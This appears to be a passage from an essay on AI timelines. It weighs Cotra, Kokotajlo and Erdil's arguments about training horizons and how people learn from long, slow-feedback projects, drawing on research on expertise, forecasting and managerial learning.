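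Cotra had pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in scientific research. She later thought that automating most machine learning research and engineering could be enough. Suppose people would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If AI systems that can only do AI research make the field ten times faster, the same progress takes one year. Cotra says in *AI Timelines* that the need to learn very new things efficiently was by far her biggest reason for expecting longer-horizon training. That need matters less for a system that stays within one field.

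AI research also seemed easier to learn without slow feedback. Developers can train a model on all the code on the public internet, as well as companies' private code and even records of programmers' keystrokes. Cotra thought most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense present in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it. A model can therefore learn more about how to program from reading code than about how to do biology from reading papers. Machine learning also has an unusually clear set of things to try, so a system can test many small changes to a model's design and keep the ones that work.

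Cotra still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but she now thought this would probably come after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research. She gave significant weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Developers might still add reinforcement learning, but with orders of magnitude less data than the initial training.

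Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The horizon was only one of the reasons. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020, and some AI benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters expected.

Her new position depends on AI systems being able to invent better ways of learning without being good learners themselves. A coding model could plausibly find many small improvements to existing methods, but it is less clear that these would add up to a system that can master an unfamiliar science. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defends this step. It acknowledges that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take huge amounts of data, but predicts that AI systems that are superhuman at AI research will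 first produce a much more efficient learning algorithm. AI systems would then need no more examples of each job than a person does, and companies could collect these in a few months.

If that is right, slow feedback in other fields doesn't delay the first stage. But this assumes that AI can become superhuman at AI research before it can learn efficiently.

### Kokotajlo's mixture of short and long tasks

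In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated how long it would be until AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Erdil, of Epoch AI.

Kokotajlo had long been less convinced than Cotra that horizon length mattered. He proposed that nearly all of the training could use quick feedback, with a small amount of long-horizon training as a "cherry on top". For a model trained on 100 trillion data points that each involved predicting the next moment, he thought 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each, or even fewer, would probably be enough. He acknowledged that making this work might take a few years of tinkering.

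A million seconds is about 278 hours, or seven 40-hour working weeks. If each short prediction takes one subjective second, the short data points take 10<sup>14</sup> seconds in total. The 10<sup>8</sup> long tasks, at 10<sup>6</sup> seconds each, also take 10<sup>14</sup> seconds. Together, the just over 100 trillion data points take 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, an average of about two seconds each. Adding the long tasks therefore only doubles the compute needed for training.

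The result depends heavily on the number of long tasks, which the table below varies while keeping the 100 trillion short data points fixed. The table uses Cotra's central assumption that the model performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, although Kokotajlo expected a smaller model to be enough.

| Million-second tasks | Share of all data points | Average horizon | Share of computation spent on long tasks | Training compute |
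|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1.01 seconds | 1% | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| 100 million (Kokotajlo's proposal) | 1 in a million | 2 seconds | 50% | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 101 seconds | 99% | 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 2.8 hours | 99.99% | 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |

Therefore, even if Kokotajlo underestimated the number of long tasks by a factor of 100, the average horizon would still be under two minutes, well within Cotra's short range. If the right share of long tasks is 1%, which Cotra originally found plausible, the average rises to nearly three hours.

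He based the figure of 100 million on the belief that learning to predict what comes next already teaches a model most of what it needs and leaves it little to learn from long tasks. He did not derive it from any experiment. Supplying 100 million long tasks would also be hard. At one attempt per task, the model would spend about three million subjective years on them. Developers might be able to generate that many long programming projects and test the results automatically, but they could not find that many company turnarounds.

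By 2023 Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo about horizon length. She regarded language models with short horizons, plus tinkering, as the default route to transformative AI, and called this the biggest adjustment in her updated forecast. Their median forecasts still differed by nine years because she thought developers would need larger models and more work to make up for weak learning during use and erratic behaviour in unusual situations. She also gave more weight to the tendency of large projects to take longer than people expect. The gap between their medians is therefore a poor guide to how much horizon length matters.

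### Erdil's doubts about transfer and coherence

Erdil gave about a 50% chance that forecasting models based on computation captured most of what mattered. If he had been confident in them, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra's forecast. But he saw no other clear route to AI that could do most human work if the models were badly wrong, and that possibility made his median much later. He thought there was a one-in-three chance that such AI would take more than 75 years.

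One of his main concerns was transfer, the ability to apply what is learned in one setting to a very different one. He expected AI systems to be excellent at some things and strangely bad at others. He gave the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which could do impressive things but reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses, even though its training data may well have included a full solution to the game. Such gaps would matter a lot if companies wanted AI systems to replace people throughout the economy.

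Cotra shared some of this concern. She cited an argument she associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah, yet people with essentially the same brains now build rockets and run companies. Language models were generalising further than sceptics had expected in 2020, but Cotra thought they still generalised far less broadly than people do.

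She did not think this would prevent transformative AI. A language model has already been trained on most human disciplines, so it has less to learn on the job than a person would. An agent could also reason aloud about what it should learn from an experience and save the conclusion in an external memory. Kokotajlo thought the abstract argument was plausible but gave it less weight for AI research in particular. GPT-4 was already fairly good at coding, and he did not think a system that could work as a remote engineer at OpenAI was ten years away.

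Erdil said in the discussion that one test result would probably move him substantially towards the others' view. Developers would train a system to learn unfamiliar video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. The system would pass if it became decent at the shooter after about a subjective hour. This would be good evidence of quick learning and transfer, but only for games with frequent feedback. A system could pass and still be unable to learn from a handful of business decisions whose results arrive a year later.

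Erdil also worried that AI systems would lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. The worry about coherence now looks less justified for software. Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which AI systems write their own versions of existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

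A model that loses track of what it is doing can't finish a MirrorCode project, which requires copying an existing program. But the original program largely determines how the copy should behave, so MirrorCode provides much less evidence about research intuition, which matters when nobody knows the answer in advance.

Progress of this kind has changed some forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He had expected such an AI to need an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three years, but he reduced that to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Cotra has since put her median forecast for a milestone weaker than transformative AI at 2031 or 2032.

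### Learning on the job since 2025

Completing a long project is different from getting better at a job. A new employee makes mistakes in the first month that they no longer make in the sixth. An AI model can learn from what it reads during a session, which researchers call in-context learning. But it normally starts the next session with the same parameters, so it keeps only what someone has written down for it. With continual learning, the model itself would keep improving with experience.

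Patel (2025) reports spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve with practice as a person would. This is one user's experience with models that are now old, and the tasks involved a lot of personal taste. But they are a good example of work that is easier to learn through practice than from written instructions.

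Updating the model's parameters doesn't yet solve the problem. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, concludes that after its initial training, a language model still needs a lot of data to acquire new knowledge from a small, specialised collection of texts. A model deployed at a company is in roughly this situation when it has to learn from internal documents.

AI models also still learn far less efficiently than people. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or about 50,000 to a million times as much. Counting everything people see and hear might raise the human figure to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and models would then use very roughly a thousand times as much data. Patel doubts that this extra input explains human intelligence, because blind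 and deaf people receive much less of it and are just as intelligent.

Larger models learn more from each example, so one might hope that size alone will close the gap. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that describes how well language models predict text, to argue that it won't. The formula is

error = E + A / N<sup>a</sup> + B / D<sup>b</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides computation between size and data in the best way, the two fractions are of similar size. Making the model infinitely large removes the first one, so the second can almost double without making the total error any worse. Because that fraction changes slowly with D, this reduces the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

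The calculation applies to models that follow this formula and does not rule out a better learning algorithm. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results might be a sign of one, if the models are learning more from each token and not just using more computation.

So far, developers have mostly made up for models' inefficient learning with more data. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the labs were close to a system that learns like a person. The argument has some force, but a company might pay for this training because customers want the skills now, or because it needs a model that is good at AI research before it can build one that learns better.

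Inefficient training can make commercial sense. As Patel points out in his essay on data, nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a developer can train an AI model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. For common tasks, the model may therefore never need to learn as efficiently as a person. But Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, also involve problems far from anything in the training data.

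Cotra's 2022 position looks better supported than her original argument. Models trained without anything like her multi-year episodes can do long, valuable pieces of work, even though they still learn inefficiently. Training on feedback that takes months or years therefore looks unnecessary for much of software engineering, and probably for a good part of AI research.

This is weaker evidence about work where good examples are rare and results arrive late. Patel estimates that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes, and that the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Developers can't do this for a kind of decision that companies make a few dozen times a decade and can't judge until years later. For such decisions, a model has to rely on what it has learned from quicker work and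 from other people's judgment, or learn a great deal from very few cases.

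## How do people become good at long projects after completing so few?

People also have to learn to do long projects from very few cases. Over a 40-year career, a scientist who finishes a major project every four years completes ten. An architect whose buildings take five years each completes eight. A drug developer whose programmes last ten years each completes four, or twelve if three are always running at once.

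Chess players get far more practice. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that masters practice for 10,000 hours. If they spend only half of that time on two-hour games, they play 2,500 games, each with a clear result the same day.

Ten results are hardly enough to distinguish good judgment from bad. Suppose one scientist's projects succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%. After ten projects each, the weaker scientist still has about a 24% chance of having at least as many successes as the stronger one. After 100 projects each, the chance is well below 1%. Yet some people seem to be reliably good at long projects. Humans may have evolved to learn quickly in general, but they can't have evolved a specific ability to run drug programmes.

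### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman mostly studied errors in judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both regard it as a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of what happened in similar ones.

People can learn good judgment from experience only if the situation contains reliable clues. A burning building may show signs that it is about to collapse, and a fire commander can learn to recognise them. Public information offers no such clue to a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect it. People also need enough practice to learn the clues, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Long projects often don't provide this, even when the clues exist. For example, a developer who cancels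 a drug programme never finds out whether the drug would have worked.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives weather forecasting as its example of a kind environment. Kahneman and Klein illustrate a wicked one with Hogarth's story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

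The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of experienced professionals in 1992 and found large differences between occupations.

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
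| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Physicists and mathematicians become experts even though they can spend years on a single problem. A mathematician can check each step of a proof within hours, whereas an admissions officer may never learn how the rejected applicants did.

Kahneman and Klein think mixed results like those in the last row are typical. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. Similarly, someone who runs long projects may be skilled at the parts that give quick feedback and have little skill at the rest. Their confidence is a poor guide to where they are skilled, because a mistaken intuition feels much like a sound one.

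### Practising the parts

A four-year project contains many shorter tasks. A scientist who runs one experiment a week does about 200 per project and 2,000 in a career, which is much closer to the chess player's total. The scientist soon learns from most of these experiments whether the equipment worked and whether the design could answer the question.

There is experimental evidence that training in a small part of a difficult skill can improve the whole. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored four forecasting tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants randomly assigned to a training course of less than an hour were 6 to 11% more accurate than the control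 group.

The course taught general habits of reasoning, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the confident US claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries had such weapons then, as did about 17% of Middle Eastern countries. These figures couldn't settle the question, but they should have made US analysts less certain.

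The gain was small, but so was the training, and the questions covered very different subjects. If most of the skill in a long project is made up of parts like this, a learner needs few complete projects. But a learner can't find out from weekly experiments whether the project was worth four years.

### Learning from other people's projects

An apprentice can learn from how other people's projects turn out. In a laboratory of 15 researchers who each finish a project every four years, a student who stays for five years sees about 19 projects end, but may have worked on only one of them.

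Experts often can't explain what they know, so watching or asking them may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The findings became a course for new nurses, who could then start with knowledge that had taken their colleagues years to acquire.

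*Language and Experience* (2025) reports a more controlled test with ten video games. Players had ten lives to learn an unfamiliar game, either from experience alone or with written advice from an earlier player. The advice helped people avoid dangerous moves and make important discoveries sooner, and it also helped when passed between people and AI models. But the earlier players had learned from quick, reliable feedback. Without such feedback, advice can pass on mistakes, as the typhoid doctor's would have.

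Organisations don't always use the experience of others, even when it is available. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* summarises research on how railway companies learned from accidents. Companies performing close to their targets relied mainly on their own experience, and used other companies' experience only after unsatisfactory results.

Someone still has to complete long projects before other people can learn from the records. An AI developer could in principle use the same records, although published ones tend to leave out failures.

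### Learning from events that almost happened

Some events are so rare that even pooled records contain few cases. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn from such events. One is to learn more from each event by studying it in greater detail. After a failed drug trial, for instance, a company can separately examine its choice of dose, patients and outcome measure. The other is to simulate experience, using near misses and hypothetical histories.

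Near misses can give people far more cases to learn from than accidents do. If one near miss in a hundred turns into an accident, an airline that has an accident every ten years has about ten near misses a year. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes near misses as early warnings that can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster.

Near misses are hard to recognise. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Understanding “almost”*, found that people judge that something almost happened when a small change to its cause would have made it happen. To judge this correctly, people need to know the causes, which is hard even at work. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of the nursing staff surveyed recognised near misses correctly.

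Hypothetical histories also depend on causal knowledge. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain, so the exercise may reveal problems that the team would otherwise have discovered years later. But like practising in a business simulation, it can only draw on what people already know or suspect.

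People can therefore learn without the complete event, but only if they understand the causes well enough to work out how it would have ended. If they misunderstand the causes, they will learn the wrong lesson and have no real outcome to check it against.

### Giving credit to intermediate steps

When a long project succeeds, it is hard to know which of its many decisions deserve credit. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, simulated how an organisation might work this out.

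The task is like a row of ten switches, each either on or off, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states. At each step, the organisation flips one switch or leaves them all alone. It gets a reward only when every switch is on, and until then it has no direct sign of whether it is getting closer. Once it succeeds, it starts again from a random state but keeps what it has learned.

What it learns is an estimate, Q(s, a), of how valuable it is to take action a in state s. Every estimate starts at zero, so the first moves are random. After each step, the organisation updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

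Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that currently looks best from there. The learning rate α is 0.2. The value of γ determines how much credit an action gets for leading to a promising state.

Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The first time the organisation succeeds, its estimate for the final step rises from zero to 0.2. On a later attempt, it reaches the state just before that step. Getting there brings no reward, but the state now has a positive estimated value, so the estimate for the action that led to it rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. Over many attempts, the estimates for earlier and earlier steps rise in the same way. If γ is zero, only the estimate for the final step ever rises.

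Denrell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated histories of 100 attempts each. The first attempt took more than 1,000 steps on average. By the hundredth, organisations that credited intermediate steps needed about 22 steps, compared with about 192 for those that didn't. The shortest route averages five steps, so even the better learners took far more than necessary. They usually wandered at random until they reached a familiar state, after which 92% of their informed moves took them closer to the goal.

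Organisations that credited the previous 30 steps improved faster at first but ended up slower than those that credited one step at a time, because their first success was mostly luck and they kept repeating the random steps that had led to it. A manager who repeats everything the company did before its one successful product makes the same mistake.

Knowledge of the last stages was the most valuable. Replacing the people responsible for states close to the goal did more damage than replacing those further back, because a newcomer's random move could undo the progress of everyone before them. The researchers compare this knowledge to a company's understanding of its customers, which lets it judge which products are ready to sell.

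Learners who get credit for intermediate steps need fewer complete attempts, but they still need at least one. In the simulation, the organisation's estimates of the value of each step remain zero until it has reached the goal once. The benefit was already large between the fifth and twentieth attempts, roughly the number of projects in a career. But the simulated organisation faces the same task every time, while a scientist's next project is usually different. People don't have to start from zero, though, since a teacher can tell them which intermediate results are promising.

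Sometimes intermediate feedback comes from the task itself. Denrell and colleagues borrow the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The safe has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, but if it is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs only about 500 tries on average. Whether people can learn to do a long project from a few attempts depends heavily on whether it provides reliable signals like these clicks.

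### What forecasting tournaments measured

In forecasting, quick and slow feedback can be compared using numerical scores. Each of the four tournaments offered 100 to 150 questions over eight to ten months. Someone who answered them all saw at least 100 outcomes in that time, which would take the scientist with ten projects per career ten careers.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes its success to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and putting the best forecasters in elite groups. The results don't look like luck, because differences between individuals were surprisingly consistent over time. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the more accurate forecasters spent longer on their judgments and updated them more often.

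Chang and colleagues found that practice improved accuracy largely independently of training. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for training, because participants chose how many questions to answer, and the keenest may have practised most. Chang and colleagues also conclude from earlier experiments that feedback is necessary for improvement but probably not sufficient.

People who forecast decades ahead get almost no chance to practise. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also estimated which countries' borders would change.

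The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Topic | Experts' average score | Non-experts' average score | Increase in error per year of range |
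|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts were clearly better than non-experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no significant difference to predictions about borders, and their accuracy fell faster with time.

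None of the experts could have learned this by making many 25-year nuclear forecasts and waiting for the results. Tetlock and colleagues compare them to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can judge the risk from the slope, the soil and the foundations. A forecaster can estimate the risk over the next five years from causes that change slowly, then calculate the risk over a longer period. If the risk is 20% in each five-year period, it is 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67% over 25. The nuclear experts' forecasts were the closest to this formula.

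This suggests that a learner can acquire some long-range skill without any complete long episodes, by combining knowledge of causes with simple arithmetic. The evidence is thin, though. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, even though many overlap, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The researchers also chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

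### Luck and simple rules

A sceptic could reply that many people with good long-term records have no special skill. If 1,000 executives each make ten major decisions with a 50% chance of being right, about 11 of them will be right at least nine times. Others will ask those 11 for advice, and they may not realise that they were lucky. Kahneman and Klein think many of the business leaders whom popular books celebrate for trusting their instincts were lucky in this way.

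Even experts often do no better than a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgment with formulas for predicting outcomes such as job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

A statistical model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert, partly because people are inconsistent. In a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time.

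Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that experience is useless, because formulas outperform human judgement mainly where the clues are weak, and even there the formulas are often wrong. Formulas also need a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. A formula for choosing drug programmes would have to be fitted to a large number of finished programmes, so it would still depend on long projects, although the learner could use other people's.

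The sceptical view is too strong as a general rule about long horizons. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political events as essentially unpredictable, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasts, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that the study had no data on forecasts beyond five years. In the later data, the nuclear experts beat a rule that always predicted no change. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Their advantage came from distinguishing between countries.

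To test whether the experts had been lucky, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if certain events had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. On a separate question, the experts in 1997 gave an average chance of 5% that anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but a nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts at 0.85 and the non-experts at 0.73 (lower is better). A single outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly, even after 25 years.

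## What do managers, strategists and founders learn from late and unclear results?

Managers see more outcomes than people who forecast nuclear wars, but the results of their largest decisions are also late and hard to interpret. Suppose the head of a furniture company decides to build a second factory. It takes two years to build and another year to reach full output. By then the company has changed its prices and replaced half its sales staff, so it is hard to tell how much the factory contributed to any change in profits. Even if the results arrived immediately, profits would also depend on the housing market and the price of timber, so a good decision could still lose money.

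Opening fifty factories would average out the effects of chance, but few companies build that many, and the next factory may be in another country or make something else. A competitor may also see the same demand and build at the same time, which can leave both companies with too much capacity even though either plan would have worked alone.

When a company builds a second factory, no one sees what it would have earned with only one. Even a profitable second factory may have been a mistake if the money would have earned more elsewhere. Waiting longer won't settle this. The manager needs a comparison, such as a similar company that didn't build.

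### How many decisions reveal good judgment?

Take an executive who gets 55% of large decisions right and a colleague who tosses a coin. Assume that the decisions are independent and that everyone eventually learns which ones were right. The company's board wants a pass mark that the coin-tosser has only a 5% chance of reaching and the executive has an 80% chance of reaching. If p is the executive's success rate, the number of decisions the board has to see is approximately

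n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]<sup>2</sup>

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. For p = 0.55, the board needs about 620 decisions, and the pass mark is 331 correct.

| Success rate | Decisions needed | Time at four a year | Time at one per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 155 years | 2.5 years |
| 60% | 150 | 38 years | 7 months |
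| 70% | 37 | 9 years | 7 weeks |

The executive makes four large decisions a year, or 160 in a 40-year career. Even after all 160, there is about a 20% chance that the coin-tosser has done at least as well.

A three-year delay in every result adds little to the board's wait, which grows from 155 years to 158. Noise adds far more. Suppose a right decision makes money 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, and the board sees only whether each decision made money. The executive's decisions then make money 51% of the time and the coin-tosser's 50%, so the board needs about 15,500 decisions to tell the two apart, which would take nearly 4,000 years.

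The same arithmetic applies to an executive who wants to know whether a new way of choosing projects has raised their success rate from 50% to 55%. But it applies only if the executive learns from a bare record of successes and failures, without studying each failure in detail.

### The beer game

The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, suggests that even ordering stock is hard to learn, although managers do it every week and the goods arrive within a month or so. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with accurate records. Their 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives at a computer company.

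Four players form a supply chain. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. The players mustn't discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

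Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5. That change was enough to make unfilled orders grow until about week 20 to 25, when the average player's backlog peaked at 35 cases. Then the beer arrived all at once, and stocks rose to a peak of 40 cases. Factory orders reached 32 cases a week on average, rising seven times as much as customer demand. Teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

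Sterman found that this formula described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer already on order that they take into account. In simulations, the best value of both was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order.

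Suppose a player is ten cases short, delivery takes three weeks, and the player ignores beer on order. If α is 0.65, they order an extra 6.5 cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery arrives, for a total of 19.5 cases to fill a gap of ten. One factory manager in the experiment had exactly these values of α and β. Their orders rose from 4 cases a week to 50, and they later had 69 cases in stock. Sterman compares such a player to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come.

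The players also misunderstood what had gone wrong. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, with peaks of 12 to 40 cases. They blamed the customers, and many said better forecasts would have helped. Some refused to believe the real figures. A player who reaches this conclusion will work on forecasting, but even a perfect forecast doesn't help someone who forgets what they have already ordered.

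One objection is that the game's rules forbid the conversations that would solve the problem in a real company. Another is that players didn't know how customer demand would behave. But when Croson and Donohue told every player the distribution of demand in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), the swings persisted. Sterman doubts that individual managers forget their own orders. He thinks the error is more plausible across a market, where each company knows its own plans but not its rivals'. In commercial construction, for example, several developers can respond to the same office shortage before any of them has finished a building.

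### When the learner has the wrong delay in mind

A decision may also have side effects that change the conditions for later decisions. A discount clears unsold stock, but customers may learn to wait for the next one. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) asked people to manage a simulated stock and varied the delays and the strength of such side effects. People controlled the stock less well when the delays were longer or the side effects were stronger.

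It is tempting to conclude that people are simply bad at this and that a more capable learner would cope. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, tested that idea with simulated managers. Each manager divides 100 units of staff time between three activities, such as production, maintenance and improving the process. Output is

A<sup>1/2</sup> × B<sup>1/3</sup> × C<sup>1/6</sup>

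where A, B and C are the amounts of time on each activity. The best split is 50, 33 and 17. There is only one peak to find, and it never moves.

The researchers compared managers who learn in four ways. The simplest does more of whatever has coincided with high output. Another tries small random changes and keeps those that help, and a third looks for correlations between activities and output. The most sophisticated knows the correct form of the equation and only has to estimate the exponents by regression. With no delay, all four got close to the best split within 240 periods, reaching 94 to 100% of the maximum output on average. A fixed, randomly chosen split gives about 75%.

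Next, the researchers delayed the effect of the first activity by up to 16 periods, while the managers still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four eventually did worse than the random split. Many also stopped experimenting when their results stopped improving, because they assumed they had found the best policy.

Earlier fieldwork at a manufacturing company explains how this can happen. When a manager cuts maintenance and tells people to work harder, output rises at once. Later, machines break down more often, and the manager demands even more work. Managers in such companies came to believe that their workers were lazy and that improvement programmes didn't work, and every month's figures seemed to confirm this.

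The simulated managers failed because they misjudged the delay. In the later journal article, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) report that all four methods reliably found the best split when the managers knew how long the delay was. In the earlier simulations, each additional period of error in the assumed delay reduced final output by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't model managers who question the assumed delay, as a wiser manager would. Their result therefore applies to learners with a fixed idea of when results should arrive, and doesn't show that slow feedback prevents learning in general.

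In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2020), Rahmandad and Gary asked experienced managers and members of the public to run a simulated service company. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that produced quick results, even when another strategy was better. The managers were more confident in their existing beliefs, so they did worse than the public when the company didn't work as they expected. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, which also used a simulated service company, found that noise hurt learning only when delays were short. With long delays, people learned so little that adding noise hardly mattered.

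Delayed results can mislead managers and still raise their companies' profits. *Time delays, competitive interdependence, and firm performance* simulates rival companies whose managers, because of delays, underestimate the returns from moves such as launching a product. They invest too little in these moves, and the rivals earn more because they compete less intensely.

### Can managers practise in simulations?

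A simulation lets someone run a company for a decade in an afternoon and then try again, which shortens the wait for results and gives them more decisions to learn from. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a simulated market repeatedly. Their average results improved, but they didn't learn why the market behaved as it did, and complex feedback lowered their results as much after practice as before.

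Explaining the task may help people more than showing them their results. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* compared different kinds of help for people managing simulated software projects. People did best with "cognitive feedback", which is information about how the parts of the task and their own decisions relate to each other. People who got guidance in advance came second.

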